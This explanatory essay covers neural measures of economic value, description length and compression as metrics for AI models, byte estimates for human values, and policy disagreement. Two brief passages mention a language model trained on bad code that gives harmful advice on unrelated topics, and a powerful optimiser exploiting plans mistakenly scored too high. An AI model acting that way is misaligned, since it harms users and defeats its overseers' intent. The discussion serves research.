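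Changing the range could also distort choices. Suppose drink B ranges from 0 to 8 drops, so the cells for B add 2.5 spikes per second per drop. While A ranges from 0 to 2 drops, one drop of A and four drops of B both add 10 spikes per second, so comparing the raw rates correctly values one drop of A at four drops of B. When the range of A doubles, one drop of A adds only 5 spikes per second, the same as two drops of B. A monkey that compared raw rates would then accept two drops of B for one of A instead of demanding four.

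*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values does not change monkeys' preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for neurons' adaptation to that range. If that is right, the choice depends on a corrected signal, and converting spikes into value requires knowing the range to which the cells have adapted. An experimenter can measure that range in the laboratory, but it is much less clear what the range would be for somebody choosing between a job offer and a year of travel.

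Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, also found that a cell's response to a given juice did not depend on which other juice the monkey could have instead. A 1999 paper by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz seems to contradict this, because the cells they recorded responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Range adaptation may explain the difference. Tremblay and Schultz presented each pair of rewards in a separate block of trials, which gave the cells time to adapt, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs.

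### Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex

Neurons whose activity tracks value might still have no effect on choices, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without affecting it. To test whether these neurons influence decisions, researchers have stimulated or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex while animals choose.

In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) summarise their earlier experiment with monkeys that saw two offers of juice one after the other. Currents of 25 millionths of an ampere or more shifted the monkeys' choices, and part of the shift depended on the ranges of the two juices. Range adaptation would explain this dependence. In the example with the doubled range, one extra spike per second in the cells for A is worth a fifth of a drop of A, or 0.8 drops of B, while one in the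 cells for B is worth only 0.4 drops of B. Stimulating both groups equally should therefore favour A. The dependence on the ranges is the best evidence that spikes in these cells contribute to value in the way the theory requires, because it is hard to see why the effect of a general disturbance would depend on them.

The 2022 experiment used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 millionths of an ampere. Stimulation during the second offer made choices more variable but did not noticeably change the exchange rate. Stimulation during the first offer did not make choices more variable. The monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing both, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison but left the values intact. The monkeys made no more errors and responded no more slowly, which counts against their having merely lost interest.

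Experiments with rodents have given conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues trained six rats to choose between food pellets with flavours such as bacon, banana and chocolate. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets in each offer. The rats' preferences were consistent across different pairs of flavours, and some exchange rates were above eight to one. The researchers then gave neurons in the middle part of the rats' orbitofrontal cortex a protein that suppresses firing under green light, and switched on the light while the rats chose.

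The light changed the rats' average exchange rate between flavours, about 1.65 to 1, by 0.3 per cent, and made their choices no more variable. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a change in the rate of about a tenth. If those neurons had supplied the values of the flavours, the rats should have started to treat pellets of different flavours alike. The light did disrupt the same rats' behaviour on a task where each reward takes more work than the last, so it was evidently affecting the neurons. The group had previously found no effect from silencing the outer part of the region.

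Other groups have found that inactivation affects choices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that inactivating the lateral orbital cortex disrupted choices between juices, though the inactivation may also have affected nearby areas that process smell. According to Ballesta and colleagues, mice with an inactive orbitofrontal cortex fell back on routines such as choosing the same juice as last time or always licking on one side. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats' economic choices depended on activity in both another part of the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region connected to it.

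These studies differ in species, task and the exact area silenced, so they may all be correct. Practice could also matter, since Gardner and colleagues' rats had months of experience and might have learned what to choose without working out values afresh. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several overlapping circuits can support the same choice. That would count against the simplest version of Glimcher's claim, because if a rat's exchange rates survive when a group of neurons stops firing, its values can't consist only of that group's firing.

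### The case against values in the brain

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally uses a common currency of value. Such a currency would give each option a single number on a scale that covers food, money, effort and everything else, and the number would describe the option itself, not only how it compares with others. They accept that people may sometimes calculate such numbers, but they object to treating this as the ordinary way of choosing and to assuming that any neuron whose firing increases with value encodes such a number.

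Value correlates with many other things. A monkey that sees a better juice becomes more attentive and aroused and moves more vigorously. Since experimenters infer value from choices, anything that influences choices will correlate with it. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it. Hayden and Niv suggest that some of the apparent value cells may only be identifying the options. Suppose each neuron responds at random but different rates to three options. The three rates can come in six orders, of which one rises with value and one falls, so a third of the neurons would appear to encode value. This is a serious objection to experiments with only a few options, but a weaker one to the juice experiments, where amounts vary in steps. With seven different values, only 2 of the 5,040 possible orders rise or fall consistently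 with value.

The neurons may also encode comparisons. When an animal sees two options in turn, the neurons' responses to the second often vary with the difference between the two values. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues found this in many of the neurons they recorded for *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019). A difference of 3 could come from values of 4 and 1 or of 104 and 101, so the difference alone doesn't determine either value.

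Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, similar to measuring length by laying rods end to end. An experimenter would teach a monkey that one picture means 0.1 millilitres of juice and another means 0.2, then show it two 0.1-millilitre pictures together for the first time. If the monkey's neurons encode value, they should respond to the pair much as they do to the single 0.2-millilitre picture. Their response should also stay the same when something other than the juice, such as repeated exposure to a picture, changes the monkey's preference. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had run the additivity test. Passing it would be strong evidence that the neurons respond to the total amount of juice rather than to familiar pictures. It would still leave open whether the values of different goods add up, since a left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together than separately.

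The requirement about preferences is harder to apply. Drawing people's attention to an item can make them choose it more often, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with their choices. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the activity follows preference and not economic value, but the attention could equally have raised the item's value. They recognise that nobody has a measure of value independent of behaviour to check the neurons against, and they call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

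### Learning what to do without learning values

Many choices don't seem to need a common currency. Someone looking for a flat may compare the rents first and consider the locations only if the rents are similar. A swarm of bees can find a good home even though each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features, and checks them badly. Scouts that find better sites attract more followers, so the swarm's decision reflects quality without any bee calculating it.

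Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn policies directly. In an actor–critic learning program, the critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring, averaged over the available actions. If an action turns out better than predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it, and if it turns out worse, less likely. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is an excellent policy, since no action brings more than 3 drops, but it's impossible to tell from the weights that the second action is better than the first, or that the last is as good as the third.

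The same thing would happen in the four-situation example. A successful learner would always take the right action, both for routine requests worth 1 point and in the emergency worth 100. Anyone who looked only at the finished weights could not tell which situation mattered more.

Some human behaviour looks like this kind of learning. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in 2015, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, which could only hurt them, over one that could only help. They seem to have learned which option to choose within each pair. This is good evidence against a stable common scale in this task, though a scale that adapts to each pair's range could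 produce the same mistake.

### Sripada's defence

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada (2026) replies that critics have attacked too simple a version of the theory. He cites brain imaging studies in which activity in certain regions rises with the expected value of goods as different as food, money and social gains. This activity also predicts how people trade those goods off. He also argues that a common currency is efficient. For example, storing a separate exchange rate for every pair among 20 kinds of goods would take 190 numbers, while a common scale needs only 20.

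Sripada responds to the actor–critic example by arguing that an agent can use a common currency while learning even if it doesn't use one when choosing. The program must count both food and safety as reward, on one scale, to calculate how much to strengthen an action. This is a strong reply to anyone who says that such programs do without value altogether. But Hayden and Niv had already accepted that these models presuppose a common scale for rewards, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what the brain represents at the moment of choice. Sripada adds that the finished policy conveys information about value because it identifies the best action. It does, but it doesn't specify how valuable that action is.

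The rewards used in learning have no natural unit either. In the simplest learning programs, the change in an action's weight is proportional to the learning rate times the difference between the reward and its usual level. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten leaves each change the same. Adding 100 to every reward also makes no difference once the usual level has risen by 100. An observer who saw only how an animal learned could therefore recover its rewards on an interval scale at best, as with utilities.

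Sripada also separates values attached to options from values attached to ways of deciding. Suppose one system in the brain estimates that option A is worth 12 and B is worth 4, while another, which has learned only a policy, recommends B. The 12 and the recommendation can't be compared, but the person can still judge which system to trust from how accurate, fast and effortful each has been. Sripada cites several experiments in which calculations of this kind predict people's behaviour better than simpler rules do. He also applies the idea to shortcuts like comparing rents first, conceding that people who use them don't choose directly by value but arguing that they learn which ones are worth using. But a value for trusting the second system doesn't put A and B on a common scale, because it doesn't determine how much better B is.

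Context can also change people's preferences. Suppose an employer is equally likely to hire candidate A, who has the better personality, or B, who has the better work ethic. Then candidate S applies, who is much like A. If the employer is equally likely to focus on either quality, B still wins half the time, while A and S split the other half evenly. B is now twice as likely to get the job as A, although neither has changed. Walasek and Brown took effects like this as evidence against a common scale.

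Sripada answers that they refute only the economists' version of the theory, in which utilities summarise consistent preferences. In the version he defends, value is part of a mechanism in which the brain gathers evidence for each option on a common scale as attention moves between the qualities, and chooses when one total is high enough. This mechanism predicts the effect instead of ruling it out. This is a good defence of the claim that brains use a common scale, but it makes the values less like lengths. The total for candidate A depends on where attention settles and on who else has applied, whereas adding a third rod doesn't change the length of the first two.

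Sripada accepts that the evidence is contested and that the theory could be false. He also agrees with Hayden and Niv on more than their papers' titles suggest, including that people often choose without calculating a value for every option. The claim that each good corresponds to a fixed number of spikes per second is much stronger than the claim Sripada defends, that the brain has a common currency.

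### What a complete neural measure would leave open

Suppose researchers solved all these problems for one monkey. They found every neuron that contributed to its choices, corrected for range adaptation, and predicted what it would choose from any menu. They could then measure how strongly each option drove its choices, in units derived from spikes per second, which is more than choices alone can provide.

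The unit might not apply to a second monkey, whose brain could have more of the relevant cells or a different range of firing rates. The researchers could rescale the two sets of numbers to match, but they couldn't tell from the neurons whether equal numbers meant equal benefits. This is the old problem of comparing utilities between people.

The measure also would not determine what is worth wanting. Hayden and Niv restrict their discussion to wanting, as revealed by choices, and leave aside how much an animal likes what it gets. Someone can strongly crave a drug they wish they had never tried, and a complete record of their neurons would accurately show the strength of that craving. The stimulation experiments show the gap between wanting and worth more directly, because adding spikes to a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex with an electrode can make the monkey choose a juice more often without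 making the juice any better.

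## Representation size as a metric for models and for values

Representation size is the number of bits that someone uses, or needs, to write down something such as a trained AI model or a statement of a person's values. The number used can be much larger than the number needed. A trained model is a file, and a statement of values could be one too. The size of a file is easy to look up, whereas firing rates are hard to record and harder to interpret.

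### Bytes occupied and bytes needed

A language model's file consists almost entirely of its weights, also called parameters, so its size is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one. Eight billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits each and 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

The space a model needs is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that rebuilds it. Ordinary compression software gives an upper bound on that length, but not a very helpful one. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that two standard programs shrank a model with 38 million parameters only to 92 and 89 per cent of its original size.

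A model's weights may have a far shorter description than the file that stores them. AlphaZero is a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. Anyone with those, the settings of the original run and enough computing power could in principle train the same network again, so a short description is enough to specify the large file. Finzi and colleagues think it would clearly miss the point to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The short description leaves out the computation needed to get from the rules to the weights.

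### Minimum description length

A short model is of little use if it explains nothing. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, therefore adds the size of a model to the size of the data once the model is available. In the two-part version, one chooses the model *M* that minimises

*L*(*M*) − log₂ *P*(data given *M*),

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model.

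Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the results of 100 coin tosses, 83 of them heads. At one bit per toss, this takes 100 bits. She could instead first tell him the coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads. If they have agreed on nine possible values, from 0.1 to 0.9, naming one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. (*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* builds a two-part code in the same way, by first naming one of nine codes.) With a bias of 0.8, each head then takes 0.32 bits and each tail 2.32.

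| Method | Bits for the model | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bias to one decimal place, 0.8 | 3.2 | 66.2 | 69.4 |
| Bias to two decimal places, 0.83 | 6.6 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| Sequential prediction | 0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

Describing the bias more precisely saves 0.4 bits on the tosses but adds 3.4 bits to the model, which increases the total by 3 bits. With only ten tosses, eight of them heads, sending even the rough bias increases the total from 10 bits to 10.4. More data justify a more precise model. According to *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a good code for *N* observations uses about (*k*/2) log₂ *N* extra bits for a model with *k* parameters, if the data come from a model of that kind. For one parameter, this is 3.3 bits for 100 tosses and 10 bits for a million.

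The last row of the table uses the sequential version, also called prequential coding, in which Alice never describes the model. Before each toss, she and Bob both estimate the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If the first four tosses are heads, heads, tails, heads, they give these results probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, so the results take 1, 0.58, 2 and 0.74 bits to encode. Bob can make the same estimates as Alice because he has already decoded the earlier tosses. The total for all 100 tosses is 3.4 bits more than if both had known from the start that 83 per cent would be heads, because they have to learn the bias along the way.

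The sequential version is convenient for neural networks because nobody has to decide how to encode millions of weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Alice sending Bob the labels for pictures he already has. They start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Bob retrains his network after each batch of labels, so he ends up with both the labels and Alice's trained model.

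Yang and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished model would have needed for the same labels. They call the difference "regret", though it is measured in bits and is unrelated to lost utility. They prove that, when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on one description length of the trained weights. On two standard sets of small images, regret also correlated above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images. Regret is more informative than file size, but it depends on the training procedure and the order of the data as well as the finished model.

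### Sixteen policies of equal size

In the four-situation example, each of the 16 policies fits in a table of four bits, one per situation, but their expected utilities range from 0 to 25.75.

A language with abbreviations would make some policies shorter, but length still wouldn't separate good policies from bad ones. Suppose again that the correct action is always to press the left button. "Always left" and "always right" are then the two shortest descriptions, though they describe the best policy and the worst. Policies P and Q press opposite buttons in every situation, so any language that treats the buttons alike gives them the same length.

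Counting the data as well as the model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each policy serves as a prediction of the right action, with 75 per cent confidence in every situation. Encoding the right action takes 0.42 bits when the prediction is correct and 2 bits when it is wrong. The list of right actions then takes 3.2 bits given policy P, which is wrong once, and 6.4 bits given policy Q, which is wrong three times. P is the better model of what to do by this standard, although its expected utility is 0.75 and Q's is 25. This happens because a mistake in an emergency adds as many bits as a mistake in a routine request.

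### File size and ability

Delétang and colleagues stored each parameter of their models in 16 bits, because rounding to this precision does not significantly affect performance. Engineers often use fewer bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention recent work in which language models kept much of their usefulness at fewer than two bits per parameter. At two bits, the eight-billion-parameter model would take up 2 gigabytes instead of 32, so if file size measured ability, the model would have lost more than nine tenths of its ability.

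The measured loss from shrinking a model depends on which scores one checks. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) reports that models shrunk by two different methods can differ by only 0.30 points in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, yet differ substantially in reasoning. It recommends that researchers report at least one reasoning benchmark alongside perplexity. A smaller model can therefore have lost real ability, and its size in bytes doesn't measure how much.

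A model's ability can also change while its file stays the same size. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, tested successive versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It needed an average of 3.29 bits to encode each token (a word or piece of a word) in a mixed collection of texts after training on half a trillion tokens, and 2.74 bits after training on three trillion. The file would have been just as large before training, when the weights were random numbers.

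### How much a language model memorises

Morris and colleagues set out to measure how much of a model's file holds information about its training data. This is hard to do with ordinary text, because a model that completes a sentence correctly may have memorised it or may just have learned the language, in the same way that a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen. The researchers removed this ambiguity by training models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn.

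Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since log₂ 2,048 is 11, a string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the same strings using the model's predictions. If a string now took 100 bits, the model had memorised the other 604. They added up these savings over the whole set, then repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The total rose until the model reached its capacity, then levelled off.

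The experiment used models of GPT-2's design with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The maximum amount each model memorised rose almost in proportion to its number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits (about 3.1 megabytes), the contents of some 36,000 strings. Its file was 13.7 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 doubled file size but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

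These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might have stored more. At the same rate, a model with eight billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, so it could have memorised at most about 0.05 per cent of the text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on patterns that also helped with new text.

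Estimates vary across experiments, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from invented facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and a different family of models, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

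The counting method can affect a measurement as much as the model does. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) covers small sets of extra weights that engineers add to a finished model. One original model needed 1,068 bits to encode a random 704-bit string, because its predictions were suited to ordinary language. Training the extra weights on the largest set of strings reduced this to about 840 bits, even for strings not used in training. The recorded memorisation was still zero, because the method counts only savings below 704 bits.

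Capacity is also a poor measure of ability. A model that has filled its capacity with memorised random strings is useless for anything except reciting them.

### Compressing text as a test of ability

A more promising score uses the compressed size of a text instead of the size of the model. If a model gives the next word a probability of one eighth, a suitable code can record that word in three bits. Better predictions give shorter files, and language models are trained to minimize this length. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces compression tests of AI back to a 1999 proposal by Matthew Mahoney and to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards compressing part of Wikipedia.

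In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The common program gzip reduced the text to 32.3 per cent of its original size, and Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9 per cent. But unpacking the text also requires the model, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With the model included, the compressed version was 14 times as large as the original.

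Counting the weights reverses some rankings. A much smaller model, with 3.2 million parameters, reduced the text to 17.0 per cent of its original size, or 17.7 per cent with its own weights included. It therefore beats Llama 2 only if the weights are counted, and at these rates only for texts of up to about 170 gigabytes. Someone who wants to archive one gigabyte should count the weights, but someone who wants to know how well a model predicts English can reasonably leave them out.

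*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many bits per character 31 models needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared this with their average scores on 12 benchmarks. It left out the size of the models themselves, on the grounds that this becomes negligible over enough text. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher. The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95 in each area, and the relation was close to a straight line.

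Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later qualified this result in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*. They tested newer programming models on several languages and on tasks such as repairing and explaining code, and found that bits per character had a nearly linear relation with the logarithm of the average score, not with the score itself. The correlation was −0.956, and a straight line fitted to the original scores had about twice the typical error. They suggest that Huang and colleagues had seen only the end of the curve, where it looks straight. The relation was weaker for single tasks, and for the database language SQL than for Python. The shape of the curve also depends on how the benchmarks space their scores, so the more robust finding is that bits per character and benchmark scores rank models similarly.

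Yuan and colleagues use compression to measure a model's efficiency. For each token, they subtract the compressed size of the text from its original size, add an adjustment, and divide by the logarithm of the computation per token. For Qwen3-8B, a token represents 33.80 bits of text and takes 2.87 bits to encode. An adjustment of −24 leaves 6.93, and dividing by 33.85 gives a score of 0.205. They chose −24 so that small and large models from the same family would score about the same. They chose different adjustments for some other collections of text, so scores from different collections are not comparable.

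This score rewards models that split text into longer tokens. Suppose two models compress the same 100 characters from 800 bits to 80, one using 20 tokens and the other 25. The first saves 36 bits per token and the second 28.8. After the adjustment these become 12 and 4.8, so if both use the same computation per token, the first model scores two and a half times as high for identical compression. It deserves some credit for using a fifth less computation on the whole passage, but not that much. Measuring bits per character avoids this problem.

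A model's rank also depends on the text being compressed. Of the 11 model families that Yuan and colleagues ranked, Llama 3 came third on English PDFs, second on computer code and last on Chinese web pages. Developers usually finish a model by training it to follow instructions and reason through problems, which can make it more useful but worse at compression. This training lowered Seed-OSS's score from 0.176 to 0.160 because it moved the model away from predicting ordinary text. Huang and colleagues limited their main comparison to models without this training for a similar reason. Compression is therefore a poor way to choose between finished assistants, though it is a good test of what a model has learned from text.

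### Compression with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues ask how much a learner with limited computing power can get out of some data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives their starting point as a two-part description length,

min { *ℓ*(*P*) + expected bits for the data given *P* },

where *P* can be any program that finishes within a time limit and *ℓ*(*P*) is its length in bits. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's "epiplexity". The remaining bits are noise as far as that learner is concerned.

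A picture of an animal with its pixels in random order takes many bits to store, but almost all of them are noise. The original picture has higher epiplexity because it contains patterns worth learning. The time limit matters for data such as the output of a good random-number generator, which comes from a short program and a secret starting number. A learner who can't find that number in the time available sees only noise. Epiplexity can be roughly estimated by adding up the extra bits a model uses to encode data during training, compared with what it would have used at its final level of skill. The 3.4 bits in the coin example are the same kind of difference. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, because the patterns may be irrelevant to it.

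The length of a message also depends on what the receiver already has. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that a message can be very short because the model, or a search tool, already contains most of the information. The reply "page 12" is enough only if the recipient has the book. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) cautions that even a program that makes zip files responds to some structure in a text. The useful question is which structure a system responds to, and we can't tell that from the amount of compression alone.

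### How many bytes would human values take?

People who want an AI system to act on human values would benefit from knowing how much information about those values they have to specify. A rough estimate posted on the web forum LessWrong is 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, or 100 megabytes to a terabyte. This covers only what a capable system would need at the start to safely learn the rest. The post speculates that a complete account might be vast.

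The estimate begins with an upper bound based on DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it fits in roughly 750 megabytes. Adding the genomes of enough crops to feed people, some basic biochemistry, and facts about the environment brings the total to around 10 gigabytes. With unlimited computing power, someone could use these data to simulate people, and then societies, and study them for as long as it took to learn what they valued. This bound leaves out whatever people value because of their particular history and culture, since the simulated societies would have histories of their own.

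No foreseeable machine could run such a simulation, so the paper next estimates the size of information in a form that a system could use directly. The high estimate assumes 100 books of 1,000 pages on each of 100 subjects, such as medicine, psychology and ecology. These 10,000 books would take up about 100 gigabytes, or perhaps a terabyte with illustrations. This total is meant only as a starting point, but it is far larger than the 10 gigabytes for the genomes because a system using the books would not need to run the simulation.

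The low figure is based on caretakers, who look after others without knowing everything about them. Ten large books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, about 100 megabytes, might be enough for a competent system to keep one species alive. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 megabytes, can noticeably change how people raise children, so the author guesses that parents learn around 100 megabytes in total. Parents also have human instincts, which an AI system lacks. To compensate, he gives the system a language model that can predict how people would react to its plans. He doesn't count the model's size because developers would build one anyway.

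### Is 99.9 per cent correct enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that dialling 90 per cent of a friend's phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. If values are like this, a trillion-byte description of them with a few errors could be worthless.

One defence of the estimate is that most of the information in any practical subject is of secondary importance. Some mistakes are quickly fatal, as when a doctor who has learned a textbook almost perfectly believes that strychnine cures colds. Others matter much less, like a fault in an aeroplane's galley. A rough guess is that bad parents are right about 90 per cent of what matters in raising children, and that parents who are right about 99.9 per cent are good, though not perfect.

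He also imagines that humans discover a planet whose intelligent species has died out, leaving its libraries, and decide to raise a new generation of its children. The humans would make mistakes, perhaps fatal ones at first. But they could consult the species' own books on parenting, and the children could complain once they had learned to talk. He thinks the humans would have a better than even chance of soon doing at least as well as abusive parents of that species.

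The percentage means very little unless we know what is being counted. A tenth of one per cent of 100 megabytes is 100 kilobytes, which is enough to hold every rule about not killing people. In the four-situation example, a policy that is wrong in one situation is always 75 per cent correct, but its expected utility is 25.5 if the mistake concerns a routine request and 0.75 if it concerns the emergency. The phone number and the aeroplane's galley are both possible cases, and the size of the description doesn't show which one applies.

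Errors may also matter more once a powerful system acts on them. A system that searches for the plan with the highest score is likely to find plans that were mistakenly scored too high. The estimate assumes a system that treats its picture of human values as incomplete, acts cautiously and keeps trying to improve that picture. If the system doesn't behave this way, even a very small error could be serious.

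### What the system already has

One reader of the estimate objected that values take much less space to specify if the system already has a snapshot of the internet. The relevant measure is then conditional size, the number of extra bits needed given the snapshot. Choosing one book from a library of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so a list of 10,000 books needs only about 34 kilobytes, compared with 100 gigabytes for the books themselves. The author similarly suggests using a bibliography of trusted sources and a program for interpreting them. But a list doesn't make a system care about the books' recommendations, and the interpreter could be larger than the list.

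The size also depends on how much computation is available to unpack the description. A participant in a related discussion on the same forum argued that a few bits would be enough with infinite computing power, because simple physical laws ultimately produced human beings and everything they learned. "A few" is probably too low, since the description would also have to specify where in the universe to look. But the size still depends on computation, as it does with AlphaZero, so any byte figure for human values is incomplete without a limit on computation.

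That discussion began with the claim that human values may be low-dimensional, meaning that a few underlying factors account for most of what people approve of. As evidence, a commenter cited experiments in which training a language model to write bad code also made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Shifting the model's internal activity along one direction, or a few, can make everything it produces more or less harmful.

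A direction is a short list of numbers. In a model with 4,096 internal signals at each step, it takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Another participant replied that those numbers don't describe goodness, because they rely on what the rest of the model has already learned. A model probably also has a direction for elephants, but nobody could use it to explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them. The 8 kilobytes are again a conditional size, because they assume you already have the model, a file of many gigabytes. The commenter accepted this and proposed a looser bound instead: if a model with eight billion parameters represents goodness reasonably well, that representation takes up at most 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

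The number of dimensions still affects how many examples a learner needs. The post that started the discussion estimates that a low-dimensional structure could cut the number of demonstrations needed to infer people's values by a factor of about 200, though it expresses little confidence in the exact figures. This reduction depends on the learner already having the right dimensions, and describing those could take any number of bytes.

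### What size can bound

A description of *n* bits can select among at most 2ⁿ possibilities. In the four-situation example, someone who can send an agent only two bits can choose among at most four of the 16 policies, and whatever the agent already contains determines the rest. Similarly, if human values required a gigabyte of information beyond what a system already contained, no one-page list of principles could supply them. The LessWrong estimate can't show that they require this much, because its figures for genomes and textbooks are guesses at what would be enough, and a shorter description might also work.

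Size doesn't determine which of the descriptions that fit is better. In the four-situation example, the points (1, 1, 1 and 100) take up four bytes at one byte each. Replacing the 100 with 0 leaves the size unchanged, but an agent that followed the new numbers would have no reason to handle the emergency correctly.

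## Policy disagreement as a measure of difference in behaviour

Policies P and Q take the same number of bits to write down, yet they act differently in all four situations. Policy disagreement measures this difference directly. Its simplest form is the probability that two policies, π and ρ, choose different actions:

*D*(π, ρ) = Σ *p*(*s*) × [π(*s*) ≠ ρ(*s*)],

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s* under the reference distribution, and the bracket equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match.

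Anyone who can observe both policies can estimate this number without knowing what either policy is for. It doesn't depend on a utility function, so doubling every utility or adding 100 to each doesn't change it. It is also a probability, so its scale is absolute and there is no unit to choose.

In the four-situation example, P differs from the best policy only in the emergency, so its disagreement with the best policy is 1/4. Q differs in the three routine situations, so its disagreement is 3/4. By this measure P is much closer to the best policy, although its expected utility is 0.75 and Q's is 25. Because the measure ignores utilities, it avoids the problem of finding a unit for them, but it also leaves out how much each disagreement matters. As with optimisation power, raising the value of the emergency would not change the results.

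The result depends on the reference distribution. Suppose the emergency has a probability of 0.001 and each routine situation has a probability of 0.333. With the same policies as before, P's disagreement with the best policy falls to 0.001 and Q's rises to 0.999. An engineer who compared P with the best policy on 1,000 randomly drawn situations would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no emergency and concluding that the two policies were identical.

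### Policies that act at random

Language models and many other systems assign a probability to each possible action and then draw one at random. For these systems, counting how often two policies choose different actions is a poor measure of how much the policies differ. If a policy presses the left button 90 per cent of the time and the right button otherwise, it and an exact copy will press different buttons 18 per cent of the time when they draw independently.

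Total variation avoids this by comparing the probabilities instead of the draws. In a given situation it is

TV = ½ Σ |π(*a*) − ρ(*a*)|,

where the sum runs over the possible actions *a*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which served earlier as a measure of how far an agent shifts probabilities, is

KL = Σ π(*a*) log₂(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)).

Both are then averages over the reference distribution. Suppose π presses left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while ρ has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Then

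TV = ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and

KL = 0.9 log₂(1.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.25) ≈ 0.33 bits.

Total variation is the probability that the two policies act differently when their random draws are coordinated to match as often as possible. It applies directly to speculative decoding, where a small, fast language model drafts text for a larger one to check. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, notes that when the models draw words at random, the larger one accepts a drafted word with a probability of exactly one minus the total variation.

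The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record π's actions in a code designed for ρ. It isn't symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the example raises it to 0.45 bits. It is also infinite if π ever takes an action that ρ never takes. P, Q and the best policy are all deterministic, so the KL divergence from the best policy is infinite for both P and Q, whereas total variation gives 1/4 and 3/4, as before.

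### From disagreement to loss

A policy's disagreement with the best policy limits how much utility it can lose, provided we know the largest gap in utility between two actions in the same situation. The policy loses nothing where it acts like the best policy and at most that gap elsewhere, so its expected loss is at most its disagreement multiplied by the gap, which is 100 points in the example.

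| Probability of emergency | Policy | Disagreement with best policy | Upper bound on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | P | 0.25 | 25 | 25 |
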